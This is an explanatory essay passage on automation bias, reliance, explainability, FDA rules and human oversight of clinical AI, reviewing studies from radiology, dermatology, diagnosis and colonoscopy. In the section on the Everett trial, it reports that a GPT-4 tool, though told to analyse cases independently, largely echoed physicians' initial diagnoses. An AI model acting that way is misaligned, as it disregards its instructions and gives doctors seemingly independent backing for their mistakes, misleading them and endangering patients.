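When the AI was wrong, students lost 9.6 points and qualified radiographers lost 4.3. The qualified group made only 39 final judgments in those cases, which is too few to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

The table's first column shows that, before seeing any advice, participants were less accurate on the examinations the AI got right than on those it got wrong. The advice moved accuracy on the two sets 18 points relative to each other, but the final answers in the second column differ by only about five points, which understates the effect. The mammogram study reported only this second kind of comparison, so differences between its cases could have made its gap larger or smaller than the effect of the advice.

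The radiography figures also have limitations. The data are from 2021, many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones, and their accuracy without AI was close to chance. People that unsure of an image have little reason to keep their first answer.

Experience seems to help clinicians resist wrong AI advice, though the studies differ on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. In the mammogram study, however, even the most experienced radiologists misjudged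 more than half of the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. Neither study had many highly experienced readers.

### Rates that measure different things

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560) among pathologists. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found that 68 clinicians, most of them nurses, accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), even though they learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct. The difference between these rates does not mean that nurses are seven times as easily misled as pathologists.

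The 7% is a share of all the assessments made with AI, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. On the same basis, the nurses' figure would be 374 out of 1,428, or 26%. Rosbach and colleagues also counted only errors by people who had first been right. Choudhury and colleagues did not ask for a first answer, so their 50% includes people who would have made the same mistake without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees reading breast images, has the same problem because it counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias.

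The choice of denominator can greatly change a result. In the CORA study, physicians abandoned a right answer to follow wrong advice 17 times. That is 2.3% of all 736 decisions, 18% of the 92 decisions in which the advice was wrong, and 35% of the 48 in which the advice was wrong and the physician had first been right. The 35% figure is the best guide to how well physicians resist bad advice. The 2.3% figure is closer to how often the problem comes up in a day's work, which a hospital would want to know, but it depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong.

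### When clinicians rely on AI too little

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used the same measures as the CORA study and got a very different result. In the experiment, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience looked at 24 sets of skin lesion images and judged whether each lesion was benign or malignant. When they were first wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10%. When they were first right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance of 86%.

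The dermatologists thus corrected 139 mistakes and introduced 82. That is a net gain of 57 correct answers over 5,352 decisions, which matches the rise in accuracy of one percentage point the study reports. If they had copied the AI whenever they disagreed with it, they would have gained 815 correct answers, or about 15 percentage points.

The dermatologists were hard to mislead mainly because they rarely changed their answers at all, so "healthy scepticism" would be a generous description. The two measures add up to about 96%, and someone who followed the AI at random would score about 100%. The dermatologists gave up right answers for wrong advice slightly more often (14%) than they gave up wrong answers for right advice (10%). Küper and colleagues report that reliance was stronger when the advice was correct, but the effect was very small.

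Rejecting correct AI advice also hurt diagnostic performance more than accepting wrong advice did in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). The study had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus markings on the image. Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. Their average age was 28.5, so resistance to new technology among senior doctors does not explain the result.

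Whether over-reliance or under-reliance does more damage depends partly on the AI's accuracy, which researchers often choose in experiments. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases when working alone, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She accepts correct advice 65% of the time when her own answer is wrong, and keeps her own correct answer 65% of the time when the AI is wrong, roughly as the CORA physicians did.

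| Errors per 100 cases | AI right in 90% of cases | AI right in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct advice she needed | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| Gives up a right answer for wrong advice | 2.8 | 14.0 |

The clinician behaves the same way in both columns, but she looks too stubborn in the first and too trusting in the second. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of one group's cases, and in the study by Choudhury and colleagues 11 of every 21 recommendations were wrong. Clinicians in experiments like these have far more chances to over-rely on the AI than they would with an accurate product. Such experiments are a fair test of whether clinicians can resist bad advice, but they are a poor way to find out whether clinicians more often accept bad advice or reject good advice.

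Trials that compare doctors using AI with the AI alone also point towards under-reliance. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 US physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But many of the physicians may never have received advice that good, because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone.

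Much of that difference disappeared in a later trial. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians paste the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4, which then compared its analysis with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and physicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored about 90%, not significantly different from either group with AI, so the trial gives no evidence that physicians improved on the AI's performance.

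Everett and colleagues took the 75% baseline from the first answers of the group that later saw the AI's opinion, so some of that group's improvement could have come from taking a second look. After physicians consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, all but one of those by a single point.

In the same trial, the AI often failed to analyse cases independently before considering the physician's answer, although the researchers had told it to. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. Measures of disagreement would miss this problem. A doctor who states a wrong diagnosis and then asks the AI for a second opinion may get what looks like independent support for the mistake.

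Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite new meta-analyses in which clinicians using a language model did better on average than clinicians alone, though results varied widely and the risk of publication bias was substantial.

### From written cases to hospital practice

Planting errors in the AI's advice helps researchers establish cause. If they randomly assign who receives the wrong advice and that group does worse, the advice is the likely reason. The researchers also know the right answer, which a hospital may learn only weeks later or never. The trial by Qazi and colleagues is convincing evidence that a faulty recommendation can mislead trained physicians even when they are free to ignore it.

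These experiments don't show how many patients in a hospital would be affected. That number depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often the clinician would have been right without it, and how often the clinician then follows the wrong advice. Written cases provide an estimate only of the last, and even that may be different on a ward. A doctor who has seen a thousand correct results in a row probably checks the next one less carefully than a participant who has just seen three wrong ones. But a doctor with a real patient can examine them again, order another test or ask a colleague, and has much more reason to do so. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger. Most randomised studies of diagnosis with language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, and those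 leave out most of what a doctor can do to discover a mistake.

Researchers choose planted errors because they are clearly wrong to an expert, but real systems may fail more on blurred scans and unusual patients, where the doctor is also likely to be wrong. In those cases, the AI's mistake would lead fewer doctors away from a correct answer, but doctors would also be less able to catch it.

The best field data come from breast screening. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Their rate should have risen if the AI's reassurance had caused radiologists to miss many cancers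 they would otherwise have found. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but radiologists may still have missed some cancers because the AI had marked the images as low risk. The extra cancers found with AI could easily outnumber a few missed this way, and the women whose cancers were missed would not be the same women who benefited.

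Field evidence on language models is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment and others did not. A classifier did little better than chance at identifying from the clinical notes which physicians had received the assessment. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly reached the conclusions that the physicians would have reached anyway, so the result is weak evidence about how they responded when it was wrong.

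Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Better evidence would require hospitals to record the clinician's judgment before the AI's result appears, the result itself, the final decision and what the patient turned out to have. Some hospitals already collect much of this unintentionally. The hospital described earlier has the trainees' first judgments on file because they report head scans at night and a senior radiologist brings in the AI result the next morning.

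## What it means to understand an AI suggestion

A doctor who does not understand an AI suggestion may lack any of three kinds of knowledge: how the model works in general, why it gave this output for this patient, or how reliable it is for patients like this one. A person can have one without the others. The engineer who built an embolism detector may not know how often it fails at a particular hospital, while a radiologist there who has checked its results every morning for two years may have a good sense of when it fails without knowing how it works.

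### Three ways to understand a clear scan

The night-shift doctor has a clear AI result, a patient with a racing pulse, and one dark branch on the scan. Suppose the branch does contain a clot.

The doctor could learn how the model works, including that it reports a clot only when some part of the image scores above a set threshold. "No embolism" therefore covers both a scan with nothing suspicious on it and a scan where one spot fell just short. But this is true of every clear result the software produces, so it can't show that this one is wrong. The engineer would be no better able than the doctor to judge this result at the bedside.

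To understand why the software gave this output, the doctor would need to know how it scored the dark branch. A useful explanation would be that the branch scored 0.46 against a threshold of 0.50, and would have counted as a clot if its edge had been sharper. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change. The doctor could then check whether the edge is sharper on the neighbouring slices. A heatmap, the more familiar kind of explanation, may highlight nothing on a clear scan. But even a counterfactual explanation could mislead the doctor, who is not a radiologist and might drop a correct suspicion on learning that the software had attributed the dark branch to blur.

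Reliability for patients like this one is a matter of test results. The pooled sensitivity of 93% averages over large and small clots and over sharp and blurred scans. Suppose testing had shown that the software finds only 60% of clots when the scan is blurred and the clot is in a single small branch, and that its specificity is still 98%. If the doctor thought a clot was 50% likely before the scan, then after the clear result

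$$P(\text{clot} \mid \text{clear result}) = \frac{0.40 \times 0.50}{0.40 \times 0.50 + 0.98 \times 0.50} \approx 29\%$$

The pooled figure gave nearly 7%. A doctor who knew the lower sensitivity would not be able to tell whether the result was wrong, but would know that it was weak evidence. The doctor could then wake a radiologist, repeat the scan or treat the patient until morning.

This doctor is therefore most likely to catch the error by knowing how reliable the software is, although that knowledge helps indirectly, by prompting a check. An explanation of the individual result could expose the error directly, but it would have to be accurate, cover what the software dismissed as well as what it flagged, and be something a non-radiologist could judge. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also emphasizes a system's intended use, limitations, uncertainty and evidence as the information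 that lets a clinician decide whether to trust, verify or reject it.

It is hard to decide which patients count as "like this one". *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, warns that skewed training data can produce results that do not reliably apply outside the population the algorithm learned from. But every patient belongs to many groups, by age, sex, build, scanner and scan quality, and the more closely a group matches the patient, the fewer test cases it contains. If the 60% figure came from only 30 clots, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 75%, and the chance that this patient has a clot could be anywhere from about 20% to 37%. Even 20% is far above 7%, so the doctor would be better off with a rough figure for the right group than a precise one for all patients.

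### The argument that a doctor must grasp the reasons

Some people think that no accuracy figure is enough, and that a clinician may act on advice only after grasping the reasons for it. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A clinician must be able to justify a treatment decision for the particular patient.
2. To do that, the clinician needs good grounds for believing the advice behind the decision.
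3. Having good grounds for believing medical advice means grasping the medical reasons for it.
4. A clinician cannot grasp the reasons behind an opaque system's output.
5. So a clinician may not act on an opaque system's output.

Few people would dispute the first two steps, and the fourth more or less follows from what "opaque" means. The dispute is about the third. (Whether ignorance excuses a doctor after a patient has been harmed is a separate question.)

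The third step is appealing because a doctor can compare reasons with what she knows about the patient. If a colleague recommends an antibiotic because a blood culture grew bacteria, and she knows the laboratory has since found that the sample was contaminated, she can see that the advice no longer holds. Knowing that the colleague is right 93% of the time would not have helped her notice this.

Reasons can also expose a flaw that accuracy tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) describes an example from the 1990s, when researchers were building models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who badly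 needed treatment. A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. The researchers noticed it because they could read this model's rules. They decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same rule, or others like it, without anyone being able to tell.

Models that read medical images can go wrong in a similar way. According to *Mask of Truth*, they may rely on irrelevant parts of an image, or on shortcuts that happened to correlate with the disease in the training data. Tests then overestimate what the models can do, and the models perform poorly on data from elsewhere.

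### The case for tested reliability

The philosopher Alex John London rejects the third step. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he argues that medicine has never met such a standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. They were justified because they had good evidence that the drugs helped. London also points out that medical theories have often been wrong, so a treatment with a satisfying explanation can still fail when tested. He prefers careful tests of a system's accuracy at a specified task to a general requirement that it be interpretable.

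*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), by Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma, defends "computational reliabilism", the view that a person is justified in believing a system's output if the process that produced it is usually right. Evidence of this reliability can come from tests of whether the software does what its designers intended and matches the world, checks that its results are robust, its record of success and failure, and the expert knowledge that went into it. None of this evidence requires the user to see why the system gave a particular output.

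Durán and Jongsma reply to the third step of the argument, about grounds for belief. They do not claim that reliability settles what to do, so the doctor still has a duty to deliberate. A doctor might be justified in believing that the patient probably has no clot and still have to weigh the remaining risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding, and ask what the patient wants.

One objection to both papers is that average reliability does not show which cases are the exceptions. Software with 93% sensitivity misses seven clots in 100, and the doctor wants to know whether this patient has one of the seven. London could answer that a drug trial does not show which patient will fail to respond either. The comparison is imperfect because when aspirin fails, the patient still has a headache and the doctor knows to try something else, whereas a missed clot may give no further sign until the patient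 collapses.

The reply is right that the doctor needs more than the average, but this need not be an explanation. It could be the knowledge that the software does badly on blurred scans, or a separate test. If an ultrasound of the patient's legs, where these clots often form, shows a clot, the doctor has a reason to treat the patient regardless of what the software reported, and needs no insight into the software. An explanation would help identify exceptions only if explanations of wrong outputs look different from explanations of right ones and clinicians notice the difference.

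*AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* argues that clinicians need well-grounded explanations that fit accepted medical reasoning, but do not need to follow each computational step. It cites a systematic review which found that the need for transparency depends on context: an accurate but opaque system can be acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions require a full justification.

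This is a sensible rule for choosing between an opaque system and an equally accurate transparent one. It is less helpful in a high-stakes case at night when, without the opaque system, a doctor who is not a radiologist would have to read the scan alone.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. In the study, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Two cases had no AI input and provided a baseline, and six came with an AI prediction.

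The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI models. One, for example, tended to predict pneumonia when the patient was 80 or older. They randomly assigned about half the clinicians to also see explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, these parts were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could notice that something was wrong.

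Biased AI predictions without explanations lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the baseline, to 61.7%. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, and the difference of about two points was small enough to be due to chance. When the AI was not biased, clinicians who saw its predictions and explanations were 4.4 points more accurate than at baseline.

Someone who accepts the third step could fairly object that a highlighted patch on an X-ray is not a medical reason, so these clinicians never had the understanding the argument requires. The study does not show that a better explanation would fail, and Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that there is still a lot to do to develop tools that explain a model's decisions in a way clinicians can understand. But a hospital has to decide whether to rely on the explanations that products provide, and the study is good evidence that heatmaps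 of this kind are weak protection.

Newer research, including the 2026 experiment with written explanations described earlier, has found much the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions in turn. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced it. The AI's prediction improved their accuracy, but the further increase with the map was not statistically significant, so there was little sign that the explanation helped.

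The same review rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In the most rigorous of the eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three types of explanation, and those who saw counterfactual explanations scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This is encouraging, since counterfactual explanations might help the night-shift doctor. However, the participants were not experts, and a person can be satisfied with an explanation and still accept a wrong answer.

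*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a more positive result from one study, in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the review also cites that study among three in which reliance on the AI was linked to over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that explanations had less consistent effects than the clinician's existing attitude to AI and whether the AI was right.

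Explanations can also be too persuasive. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that well-designed explanations may partly make up for the trust a system loses by being unreliable. Patients should not welcome this effect, even if a company would, because the loss of trust was justified.

Explanations may be more useful before a system reaches the ward. The researchers who discovered the asthma rule had time, many patients' records and no urgent decision to make. Developers or hospital staff who look through several hundred heatmaps can notice that a model keeps responding to the ribs instead of the lungs, but a clinician who sees only one heatmap has to guess whether an odd highlight is a fault or a quirk.

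### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, whether the government regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether clinicians can check the reasons for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

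The software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

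For software to pass the last test, the FDA recommends that developers state its intended use and patients, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The description should let clinicians judge whether the data used represent their patients. The software should also give relevant details of the individual case, including any missing or corrupted data. The FDA therefore wants clinicians to have some of each kind of understanding, but it asks for the least detail about how the model works, where a summary of the general approach is enough.

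One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its label describes the purpose, the users and the outputs. It still fails because the clinician is not properly told which information the program considers, cannot see how the training cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, and cannot learn which variables most influenced the recommendation. The second fault concerns the program's reliability for patients like the one being treated, and the third concerns the reasons for the individual output.

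A program can also fail the test because of when clinicians are meant to use it. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the test, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It also cites automation bias, which it expects to increase when action is urgent. A sepsis alert therefore remains a medical device however well its advice is explained. The National Law Review, commenting on the version issued earlier in January, pointed out that "time-critical" could cover many healthcare settings. The embolism software is a device because it analyses CT images, so no explanation of its output could change its status.

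An opaque tool that fails the test can still be sold, but the FDA oversees it as a device and, depending on its risk, may require the developer to submit evidence first. The law therefore treats a clinician's ability to review the reasons as an alternative to government oversight of the product. Unlike the third step of the argument, it does not require clinicians to understand the reasons in order to use the product, and in that respect it is closer to London's view.

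That arrangement protects patients only if clinicians actually review the reasons. The test concerns what the software is intended to enable, and the FDA says developers may need to test usability in some cases but does not require proof that clinicians catch errors. Physicians in the CORA study could read the passages behind each answer, and when they accepted a wrong answer, a passage often appeared to support it. Actual use can also differ from intended use. A reference program designed for unhurried decisions might pass the test, but a doctor could still consult it in an emergency.

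### When the AI is better than the doctor

Requiring doctors to understand the reasons for an AI's suggestion is easiest to defend when the doctors are at least as good at the task as the AI. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that was much better than the doctors it was compared with, and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how it decides what to ask about the patient's history and examination, orders tests based on what it learns, and updates its working hypotheses as results come in.

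The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. An earlier account, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how they turned each published case into a step-by-step encounter in which the doctor or AI had to choose questions and tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

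The comparison was with individual physicians, but a hospital would normally call in specialists for cases this puzzling. The cases were also simulated, so the study did not measure whether patients would do better. Even so, a 47-point lead is large enough to change what we can expect a doctor's review to add.

Suppose a physician reviews the system's diagnoses in 100 of the hard cases. It is right in 83 and wrong in 17. Her review improves on the system alone only if she corrects more of the 17 than she spoils of the 83. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and she corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and discards a share $d$ of its right ones, her review raises accuracy when

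$$c(1-a) > d\,a, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{c}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

At 83% accuracy, the ratio on the right is about 4.9, so the clinician must be nearly five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to discard a right one. The CORA physicians had a more accurate system and needed a ratio of seven. They corrected 34% of wrong answers and discarded 10% of right ones, a ratio of about three.

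A physician who rejects every diagnosis whose reasons she cannot follow would probably do badly by this measure. On cases that physicians solve 36% of the time, she will often not see why a correct diagnosis is correct. Following the third step of the argument would then give some patients a worse diagnosis so that their doctor could explain it.

Checking a diagnosis can be much easier than finding it. A physician who would never have thought of a rare infection can still order the test for it once somebody suggests it. A system that works step by step could make checking easier by showing which questions it asked, which tests it relied on and which alternatives it considered. That record might not accurately describe how the underlying model reached its answer, but this hardly matters for checking the diagnosis, because a positive test for the infection supports it either way.

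The reply about exceptions still applies to a system this accurate. The 83% was measured on unusual published cases and the 80% on emergency cases, so neither is the system's accuracy for a particular hospital's patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. The results would be better evidence of its reliability for real patients, at least those who resemble the patients in Boston.

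The physician may also have information that the system lacks. MAI-DxO can use only the answers and results it receives. A doctor in the room may notice that the patient is too confused to give a reliable history, or that the blood sample came from the person in the next bed. She can correct such errors even if she could never have made the diagnosis herself and doesn't know how the system reached it.

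## When human oversight works and when it becomes mere approval

A doctor who reviews an AI system's suggestions protects patients only if she rejects some of the wrong ones and accepts nearly all of the right ones. If she approves everything, patients get what the software alone would have given them, with a doctor's signature added. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality calls the clinician in this position the "final filter" and cautions that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

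### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the AI, the skill to interpret it, time to do so, the authority to reject the advice, and feedback on which decisions turned out to be wrong. A hospital can have a doctor sign every decision without providing any of these.

Suppose a program summarises a patient's record and then recommends a drug. If the summary leaves out an allergy and the doctor reads only the summary, she has no independent evidence and cannot catch the mistake, however careful she is. Breast screening reduces this risk by having readers assess mammograms separately, with a set procedure for settling disagreements. Health Education England's NHS guidance, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, predicts that AI will be safer in workflows that keep this independence.

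Reviewers often lack the skill to check the software where it is most useful. A hospital has the most to gain from an embolism detector at night, when no radiologist is on duty, but the doctor reviewing its output then cannot read the scan well. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note a related irony, that developers build many AI systems to make better decisions than the human experts who then have to supervise them.

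Hospitals often buy AI software to save time, so clinicians tend to lose the time they need to check its advice. If a radiologist needs six minutes to read a scan and the hospital allows two because the AI has already read it, she can check what the AI marked but cannot search the rest of the image. Even with enough time, her attention may fade if the system is rarely wrong.

Most doctors have the formal authority to override an AI system, but a hospital can make that authority hard to use. If accepting a suggestion takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a call to a senior colleague, a tired doctor has a reason to accept. In the extreme case, the reviewer has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.

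Clinicians rarely find out whether the software was right, because patients leave their care. An emergency doctor who sends someone home may never hear that another hospital found a clot the next day, so she cannot learn which scans the software gets wrong. Such feedback is not enough on its own, though. In the vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians learned the right answer after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

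Sterz and colleagues hold, more abstractly, that an overseer is effective if and only if she has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own attention and actions, and fitting intentions. The last condition explains why defensive deference is a failure of oversight. A doctor who defers defensively may have the evidence, skill, time and authority to protect the patient, but she is protecting herself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the work more motivating and satisfying could encourage better intentions, but that would not remove a fear of being sued.

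### How a careful reviewer can add errors

In an invented example, an AI system makes suggestions in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 20. She also wrongly rejects 3% of the 950 correct suggestions, which adds 28.5 errors on average, for a total of 48.5. Reviewing all 1,000 cases therefore prevents a net 1.5 errors. If she wrongly rejects 4%, the total is 58, which is worse than no review.

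| Reviewer | AI errors left | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly rejects 1% | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly rejects 3% | 20 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly rejects 4% | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly rejects 8% | 5 | 76 | 81 |

In general, if the AI is right in a share $a$ of $N$ cases, and the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its wrong suggestions and discards a share $d$ of its right ones, then

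$$\text{errors after review} = N\,[(1-a)(1-c) + a\,d]$$

Review reduces errors only when $d$ is below $c(1-a)/a$, which is about 3.2% with these figures. This is the condition given earlier for MAI-DxO in a different form.

As the AI improves, a reviewer must wrongly reject less of its correct advice to reduce errors overall. Suppose an upgrade cuts the AI's errors from 50 to 10 per 1,000 cases, and the reviewer still catches 60% of them and wrongly rejects 3% of the correct advice. She now misses four errors and adds about 30, so patients suffer about 34 errors instead of the 10 they would suffer without her. Even a hospital that has shown that its reviewers reduce errors would have to check again after every major upgrade.

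Real reviewers may be well outside the limit. If they corrected wrong answers and discarded right ones at the same rates as the CORA physicians, the 50 errors would become nearly 130. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the CORA physicians were answering difficult questions with a system that was wrong more often.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If the AI's 50 errors are all missed clots and the reviewer's added errors are all needless blood thinners, the reviewer who wrongly rejects 4% has prevented 30 missed clots but caused 38 needless treatments. Many doctors would accept that trade. The formula also assumes that the reviewer's decision is final. If rejected scans go to a radiologist instead, most of the 38 wrong rejections become extra readings, which take time but do not harm patients unless the delay matters.

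### Whether working with AI erodes skill

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as they get used to the AI. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

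*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021, with the AI on for some days and off for others. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

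The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months. Sánchez adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

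The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the only change had been that doctors became dependent on the AI, we would expect the rate with AI to exceed 28.4%. Perhaps the doctors searched less carefully even when the AI was on, or there was less to find.

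Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But their experience also makes it unlikely that they forgot how to find adenomas in three months. A lapse in effort is more plausible, and the researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. The researchers later replied to critics that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

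A Norwegian trial supports the idea that any effect is temporary. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% for the seven less experienced doctors. After adjustment, the less experienced doctors' final rate was not significantly different from their first.

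The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The results may also differ because the studies counted different things. The Norwegian measure excludes the smallest polyps, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so both results could be right if doctors who are used to AI miss mainly minor growths. The Norwegian trial also cannot rule out a sizeable loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

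The two studies give reason to worry about doctors' attention on days without AI, but they are weak evidence of lasting loss of skill. They also leave out trainees who use AI from their first examination. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Such trainees may be most at risk, because they may never develop the skill that a reviewer needs.

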